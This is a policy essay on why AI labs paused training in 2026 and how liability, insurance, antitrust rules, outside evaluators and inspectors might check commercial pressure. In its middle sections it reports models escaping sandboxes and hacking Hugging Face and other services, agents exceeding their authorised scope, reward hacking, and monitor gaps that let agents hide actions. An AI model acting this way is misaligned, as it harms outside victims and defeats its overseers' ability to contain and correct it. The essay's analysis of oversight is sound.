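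The lab can also argue that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that every other model it tried could do the task in Amazon's report, and that claim would be useful in such a case. The lab's lawyers could add that a criminal's deliberate choice broke the link between the model and the harm. Victims have a better chance of winning when an agent breaks into a system by itself, because there is no human attacker to blame and the lab's logs may record each step.

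A government tester's report can also help a victim show that the danger was foreseeable. A lab that launches a model after AISI has warned it about a flaw can hardly claim otherwise. The victim's lawyers could demand the lab's copy of the report even if AISI keeps its own confidential. This gives the lab a reason to fix what testers find, but also a reason to avoid testing or to ask testers to report problems by phone instead of in writing. If the law required testing, labs could no longer refuse it to avoid learning about flaws.

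A lawsuit can cost an AI company more than a regulator's fine. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, Sellers reports. The settlement was about eleven times the largest fine the European Commission could have imposed on the company in December 2026. That fine would have been about $138 million, based on 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, a figure thezvi quotes from a Wall Street Journal report. Victims of a cyberattack may find it harder to sue, because they may never learn which model the attacker used, while the authors who sued Anthropic could point to copies of particular books.

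### When would an insurer demand safer conduct?

An insurer that pays for a lab's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge risky labs more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a lab with less to lose from an accident may take less care. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

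He argues that the potential benefit is greatest for catastrophes that hurt people other than the lab's customers. Customers do little to protect strangers, and the threat of a lawsuit is weak when the damage exceeds what the lab could pay (lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof").

Suppose a $300 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, so society should want it. A lab with $130 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so the precaution saves the lab only $130 million in expected payments. A lab that cares only about money will skip it. If an insurer had to pay the whole $1 trillion, it could offer the lab a premium discount worth more than the precaution costs.

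No insurer is likely to take on that much risk. Anthropic says in its prospectus that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and calls the market for AI insurance "nascent", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Many insurers are also pulling back from smaller AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. Frontier labs would have trouble meeting the conditions of some specialised AI policies, which either cover only a named model used for a declared purpose or exclude systems that the policyholder can't explain.

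Insurers would demand safer conduct from a lab if they had to pay for large losses, could check what the lab was doing, and did not fear losing its business to a more lenient insurer. The last condition often fails. Trout cites critics' examples of insurers who charged too little to win customers, or who encouraged box-ticking that reduced lawsuits instead of accidents.

Trout therefore wants a law that requires frontier labs to insure against catastrophes but leaves routine accidents to the ordinary insurance market. The major labs would share a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. Since an accident at any of these labs would cost it money, the insurer could pay for safety research that no single lab would fund. The law would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a lab that insures itself is accountable to nobody else.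 Trout also favours making labs pay damages without requiring victims to prove negligence.

Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he may be optimistic about what insurers can do, although the company did not fund his paper. A mutual owned by the labs could become lenient if its owners all wanted to launch quickly. It would also have no history of catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so it would have to rely on test results, and AISI or the US center could help with those. If the law banned labs from operating without a policy, and the mutual refused to renew a lab's policy until the lab fixed a flaw that AISI had found, the lab would have a strong reason to follow AISI's advice.

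Without such a law, a lab with $130 billion can manage without most insurance. Its directors may care more about being insured than the company does, because shareholders can sue them personally. Sellers reports that insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is becoming more expensive. The rising cost could make a board more careful about its records and public statements, but there is no public evidence that an insurer has made a lab delay a model.

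### Agreeing to slow down without forming a cartel

According to thezvi, Anthropic makes clear in its prospectus that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The company has a commercial reason, since a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals.

Competition law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict output. If carmakers agreed to postpone their new models, buyers would have fewer choices and the companies could keep charging high prices for old ones. American courts usually treat such agreements as illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses. An AI lab's lawyers could reasonably worry that a court would treat a joint pause with other labs the same way.

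*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that worry about antitrust law can prevent useful cooperation even when the law would allow it. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. Felstead notes that until that year the FTC and the Justice Department had joint guidelines acknowledging that competitors sometimes need to work together.

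The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Reporting accidents to each other or testing each other's models is less risky because it doesn't stop any lab from launching a model. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already share some safety information. Sharing launch dates or prices would be riskier because labs could use the information to compete less. An agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold is riskier still because it directly limits what the labs sell.

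A government could permit a pause in several ways. The Justice Department could review a proposed agreement in advance and say it did not intend to sue, although customers still could. Congress could give more protection by passing an exemption. Felstead suggests modelling new laws on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. One of those laws already spares registered research partners from triple damages. But a pause restricts sales as well as research, so it would probably need its own provision.

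The government could also order each lab to wait. Competition law would then be much less of an obstacle, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. But American officials don't clearly have the legal power to give such an order.

Any exemption would need protection against abuse. Two labs that were behind schedule might agree to delay their next models and use safety as a pretext. A public safety body could prevent this by deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold and when the pause should end. Officials could also limit the pause's length and forbid the labs to discuss prices. This role would give AISI or the US center influence over several labs at once, but only if the labs had agreed in advance to accept its findings.

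A legal pause would still not bind companies that did not join it. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leading labs stopped work for a month while open-weight developers kept up their pace, the open-weight developers would close about a quarter of that gap. If the labs postponed only their launches and continued their research, they would lose less of their lead, but the pause would not reduce the risk of accidents during training.

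## What made the labs slow down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. In September OpenAI paused again and cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. The companies made these decisions themselves, and there is no public sign that a government ordered any of them. The table therefore leaves out the restrictions that the US government imposed on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June.

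| What slowed | Trigger | Length | Part played by public bodies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of its latest models | Break-in at Hugging Face in July, then early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | None known | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: development and release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own tests of its hacking ability | Several weeks | OpenAI told the White House | Released on 3 September |
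| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days | None known | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Cancelled | AISI had found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic: some hacking tests and higher-risk training | Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training | AISI reported a further incident | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
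| Meta: a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | None known | Unknown |

Meta's case is the hardest to assess. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

GPT-6 Astra's delay is also hard to measure because OpenAI had not published a launch date. The company announced the slowdown on 7 August and released the model 27 days later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

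The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra had much the same effect as a delay. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model.

If OpenAI's two training pauses delayed later launches by as long as the pauses lasted, they deferred about $685 million in revenue. This estimate uses the company's $50 billion run rate and the earlier guess that a new model raises sales by 20%. The true figure may be much lower, since other work continued during the pauses.

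### Why the Hugging Face break-in mattered

In July OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The models ran without their usual safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped through a software vulnerability, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and broke into Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

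The victims were not involved in the test, and OpenAI had not yet decided to release anything, so delaying a launch would not have protected them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's safeguards had also been in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the protections on the company's public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's internal monitoring focused on the work it considered most dangerous and didn't cover every test in which a model used software tools.

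OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

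Some of the costs are permanent. OpenAI now has detectors that monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running a monitored model.

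These measures didn't prevent the September incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the outside chatbot. During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The company had left some services connected for tasks such as logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline.

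OpenAI says its agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside AI risk groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

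### Tests, victims, staff or regulators?

A lab might slow down because of its own test results, harm to outsiders, pressure from employees and the public, or fear of regulation. By August all four were present, so timing alone can't show which of them caused the slowdown.

Anthropic's decisions earlier in the year suggest that a lab's own checks can be enough to bring about modest changes. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, for about a month, the company froze changes to its training environments, the sets of tasks that models practise on. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy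 work.

Anthropic took these steps months before the break-ins came to light. But this account comes from its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful all along.

Anthropic halted tests and training only after its models had broken into real organisations. The models had internet access because somebody had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Anthropic later conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so that testing can't explain the halt. Anthropic uncovered the incidents through its own investigation, which it began because OpenAI had disclosed its July escape.

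AISI played a smaller part. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. Anthropic lists this among the incidents it was responding to, but it had disclosed the three break-ins five days earlier and would probably have paused anyway.

The Astra slowdown is better evidence for the effect of a lab's own tests, because Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acted on preliminary signs that the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. At that level a model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. But OpenAI might have been less cautious about preliminary signs if it had not been dealing with the July break-in.

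Harm to outsiders clearly mattered in July, but in September OpenAI seems to have been reacting to the failure of its containment rather than to the amount of harm. Reaching a chatbot was much less serious than hacking five services in July, yet OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for nearly as long. By late October it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it knew the July victims were not isolated cases.

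There is less evidence that employees forced these decisions. By 19 August the frontier labs had joined in a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic says that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone, which is different from the coordination the letter called for. Because senior leaders also signed, the letter is weak evidence that staff put pressure on management. Employees may have pressed harder in private.

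Fear of regulation is hard to detect because a company gains little by admitting it. OpenAI had seen what Washington did to Anthropic in June, and the European Commission had just gained its enforcement powers. A lab could hope to avoid something worse by pausing first. But new American rules looked unlikely in September, when, according to MeriTalk, President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. Fear of such rules therefore explains OpenAI's pause that month poorly, although the company could still have worried about export controls or the Commission.

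Few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had cared only about sales.

We can't settle the question from the labs' own statements either. In mid-August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days after Axios reported this, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks following the incidents. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant only that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also judges Anthropic's pause to be smaller than OpenAI's. But anyone relying on the first statement would have thought Anthropic's training was continuing as normal.

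The public record best supports the limited conclusion that visible containment failures came before the broadest halts, and that regulators had no known direct part in those halts. To learn more, outsiders would need the minutes of the meetings where managers chose to pause, or a case in which a lab's tests found something as alarming as the July break-in but nobody had been hurt and no journalist knew. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to such a case, but OpenAI had already had two public incidents by then.

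### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before 2026, Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself, to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

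Jared Kaplan argues that unilateral commitments make little sense while competitors race ahead, and his argument has some force. If the most careful lab stops and the others continue, the others will still build dangerous models, and the careful lab will have less money and influence when they do. The race model described earlier supports his argument.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when keeping it is expensive, a point Tech Trenches made in its headline, "Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford". The new condition may also rarely apply, since Anthropic might reasonably say that a typical seven-week lead isn't significant.

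Events in summer 2026 supported both sides of the debate over whether labs need written commitments to slow down. Anthropic paused some training without its old pledge in place, so a lab doesn't always need a promise to make it stop. OpenAI slowed Astra under a written policy it had kept, the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards in place.

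Neither case involved a lab having to stop for months while its rivals moved ahead, which is the situation Anthropic and its critics disagree about. The 2026 pauses were short, most covered only part of a lab's work, and the two leading labs were slowing down at about the same time. A lab under that much pressure could also rewrite its policy before the policy required anything, as Anthropic did.

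### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

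Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

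METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. This is a stronger position than evaluators had seemed likely to get, since Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

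Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and talking to Hugging Face. None of these organisations is a public body, and Anthropic chooses which ones to admit.

That choice is the main threat to METR's independence. At least METR isn't short of money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, about seven times the US center's yearly appropriation. But it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a group with deep access to Anthropic's systems will be a more attractive target.

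Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell sells security services and has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but he is right that six people each working 21 days a month have 126 person-days to cover everything Anthropic trains, tests and releases.

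OpenAI's progress is less clear. METR and Redwood's pilot review shows that OpenAI has let outsiders examine its internal systems, but this began before Altman could match Amodei's pledge. A matching arrangement would give evaluators ongoing access and the right to publish without permission.

If Anthropic broke its promise, METR could say so publicly, and customers, investors or officials might then respond. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR on site or to delay a model because of what METR finds.

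### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways.
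2. An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the auditors.

The first layer covers training as well as released products, so it addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But none of the four layers commits a company to pause or defines a danger at which it should. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, a small step towards the coordination Amodei wanted.

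Each company picks its own outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could admit a team like METR's while another pays a consultancy to review its paperwork, and both could say they had complied. Anthropic's announcement about METR cites the accord and is the clearest public evidence so far that a signatory has acted on the third layer.

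Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a breach brings no automatic penalty. Its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority the role carried, or whether it included setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models.

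Andrew Ferguson, another of the leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, his agency could treat the claim as deceptive. The agency would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an auditor, received a bad report and launched the model anyway.

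## Which protections against commercial pressure have worked in other industries, and could they work for AI?

Drug makers, aircraft builders, nuclear plants and banks can lose money while waiting for safety checks. Governments have tried to make those checks fast or independent enough by charging companies for them, delegating them to company staff, stationing inspectors on site and letting industries regulate themselves. All four have mixed records, but they worked best when the checker's income didn't depend on pleasing the company and a regulator was ready to stop the product.

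### Fees and deadlines for new drugs

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Critics complained for years that the FDA was too slow, and in 1992 Congress and the industry agreed that drug companies would pay fees and the FDA would hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. The agency promised to finish 90% of reviews on time, which now means six months for drugs that meet an urgent need and ten months for most others.

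Fees from drug companies paid for 7% of the FDA's drug-review programme in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By 2025 they paid for 77% of a programme that cost $1.76 billion and employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. An application with clinical data cost a company $4.3 million that year, RAPS reports.

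The FDA pools the fees it collects, so a company can't use its fee to buy a friendly review. The law also requires the agency to spend a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews, so that Congress can't just replace its own funding with fees. Even so, public funding for the whole agency rose only about 2% between 2021 and 2026, while fees rose more than 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

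The industry has more influence over the deadlines. It negotiates them with the FDA every five years, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. If the FDA misses too many, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether this pressure led to mistakes. They compared drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA said it couldn't replicate their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then published a correction, admitting his team had missed four or five warnings but saying the FDA's records had errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between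 FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) repeated the analysis with more drugs and more statistical controls, including the disease each drug treated and the drug's novelty. In another reply from FDA economists, *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this second study also contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations.

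| Analysis | Drugs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 study, as first published | Approved just before a deadline or at other times | 14% had severe safety problems, against 3% |
| 2008 study, corrected | 88 just before a deadline, 226 at other times | 15%, against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | New drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 | Odds of a new black-box warning 3.3 times as high, and of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high |
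| Schick and colleagues | The authors' cleaned data, with other controls | No robust or statistically significant link |

The corrected gap of 10 percentage points is based on about 13 drugs with problems in one group and 11 in the other. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 points, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result a good deal.

The FDA may also spend longest on drugs whose safety is hardest to judge, which would make approvals just before the deadline look worse even if nobody had rushed. That explanation is incomplete, because the comparison group includes drugs that missed their deadlines, and those were presumably hard to judge too.

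The effect on timing is much clearer. After the six-month deadline began, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such jump before the deadlines. The deadlines therefore changed when the FDA made its decisions, but it remains uncertain whether they made those decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even if they did, the benefit of faster access to useful drugs could outweigh the harm.

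### Could AI labs pay for their own tests?

A testing fee would cost AI labs very little. If they paid $4.3 million for each major model and together launched 20 a year, the fees would raise $86 million, more than eight times the US center's appropriation. At the example lab, where launching a day sooner is worth about $36 million, a new model would earn back its fee in under three hours.

A tester funded by company fees would risk depending on a few companies for most of its budget. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised American savings banks until 2011, was funded by fees from the banks, and Washington Mutual alone supplied up to 15% of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that the office's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual from 2004 to 2008 but didn't force the bank to correct them adequately. Its collapse in September 2008 was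 the largest bank failure in American history. Banks could also change regulators by changing their legal form, so a strict regulator could lose income.

An AI testing body might have only five or six large payers. A law could protect it by setting the fees, pooling them, requiring a minimum of public money, and making every large developer pay whether or not it cooperates. A fee based on revenue would be better than a per-model fee, which a lab could avoid by calling a new model an update.

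The FDA's review deadlines are harder to copy for AI. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, but under the voluntary American process for AI, a lab can launch after 30 days even if the testers haven't finished. The lab can therefore gain by handing over the model late or by sending a new version on day 25. A binding review period would need to start only when the tester has full access and pause when the lab changes the model significantly.

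A fixed testing period for every lab would hold back a careful lab's rivals too, as the shared safety rule does in the race model. But if several labs submitted models in the same month, a small testing body would face the same last-minute rush as the FDA.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines mainly harm the last stage of a drug review, when officials settle the label warnings and the plan for managing risks. AI tests often end with a check of whether a fix worked. A law could reserve the final week for this check and extend the review if the fix failed.

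### Boeing's staff approved parts of Boeing's planes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. They know the aircraft well and are available throughout its development, but the manufacturer pays them.

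Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The plane had new flight-control software called MCAS that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) blames Boeing's engineering and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributes to regulatory capture. During the 18-month investigation behind the report, the committee received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found similar weaknesses. In some cases the same Boeing engineer had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to a passage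 of the inspector general's report quoted by World of Aviation.

The delegated employees could also fail to pass on what they knew. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't relay them to the FAA, and the design didn't change enough as a result. FAA officials didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing had commercial reasons to present the software as a minor change. The MAX was competing with a new Airbus, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model.

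The FAA's penalties for Boeing were small. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged, among other failings, undue pressure on staff doing work the agency had delegated to the company, HSToday reports. That is about 1% of the list price of one 737 MAX 8. The Senate Commerce Committee later reported that the FAA was again investigating undue pressure at Boeing.

These investigations show how delegation failed on one aircraft, but not how often it fails. The FAA delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer, and government engineers might have missed the same flaw. The evidence best supports a narrower lesson, that delegated checks need a regulator that can understand them, and the people doing them need a direct way to report concerns.

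### Who should choose a lab's auditor?

An outside AI auditor is more independent than a Boeing employee, but the White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for two years. They randomly selected some plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants also cut their pollution, even though the rules and penalties for polluting hadn't changed.

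This experiment is better evidence than the Boeing investigations because it had a control group. AI labs could likewise pay into a fund, and a public body could choose each auditor and repeat some of the tests. But there are few skilled AI auditors, and pollution is much easier to recheck than a model's behaviour. Even honest testers can disagree, as AISI and OpenAI did about GPT-6 Astra.

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out assessments. Federal agencies would make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't need AI companies' money. Some already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department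 contracts, so adding them to the process should be manageable, though it would still take time and money.

The proposal would deal with the main weakness of company-paid audits, but the Pentagon, which is in a legal fight with Anthropic, would designate the assessors. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts might hesitate to clear a company the Pentagon dislikes, or to criticise a model the Pentagon wants to use. Publishing the centres' methods, and as many results as security allows, would make either bias easier to detect.

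The centres would also need to hire experts who can earn seven-figure pay packages at the labs. If their staff could only check a lab's paperwork, the centres would repeat the FAA's problem of relying on safety assessments it didn't fully understand.

### Inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They have a legal right to enter any part of the plant without notice, and the operator can't send them away. The commission normally moves inspectors after seven years to stop them getting too close to the staff. It can also shut the plant down.

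Even so, having inspectors on site didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner objected to the cost, and the commission let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed the shutdown largely to save the company money. The officials already had a warning and the power to act on it, so better access would not have solved the problem.

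The evidence that close supervision can work is stronger for large banks. The biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so a bank might get more attention than a similar bank in another district. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser matched such banks and found that those with more attention held less risky loans and had less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. The matching can't rule out every other difference between the banks.

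Examiners can also become too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. He interviewed about two dozen people, mostly current or former Fed officials, who described a culture in which staff feared speaking up and waited for consensus. Some examiners depended on banks' goodwill for information, and one said capture had set in within three weeks. Interviews can't measure how common this was, but the interviewees had little reason to make their own institution look bad.

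METR's staff at Anthropic already work somewhat like resident inspectors, but only because the company invited them. A law could give a public body's inspectors the same access and forbid labs from ending it. The inspectors could examine finished models and also watch training and internal tests, where agents escaped in 2026. The European Commission can already demand employee-level access for an evaluation, but the rules don't provide for permanent inspectors inside a lab.

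Thirty inspectors, six at each of five labs, would cost $15 million a year at $500,000 each. That is a small price for observing the industry's most dangerous work, but it equals the US center's entire 2026 budget, including its loan, so the center would need a much bigger budget.

To make inspectors less deferential to the labs, the public body could rotate them among labs every year or two, make them wait before taking jobs at labs they have inspected, and have colleagues at headquarters write the final assessment. Inspectors should also be able to record a disagreement without a supervisor's approval, so that managers can't suppress an early warning. Frequent rotation has a drawback, because a new inspector needs months to learn a lab's systems.

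A nuclear inspector can check a pump against the conditions in the plant's licence. Without similar conditions for AI training, an AI inspector could report that something looked dangerous but would struggle to prove that the lab had broken a rule.

### When companies police each other

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so those who run the worst plants are embarrassed in front of their peers. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

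Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common sign of operating problems, fell from several a year at a typical plant in the early 1980s to fewer than one by about 2000. INPO deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say exactly how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules in those years and owners wanted to avoid losing revenue during shutdowns.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Joseph Rees argues that the institute was effective partly because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stood behind it. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant hadn't improved enough. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's private criticism had much more effect once the company was losing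 money on the idle plant. INPO wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and top executives left.

American chemical manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits and didn't expel companies that ignored the codes.

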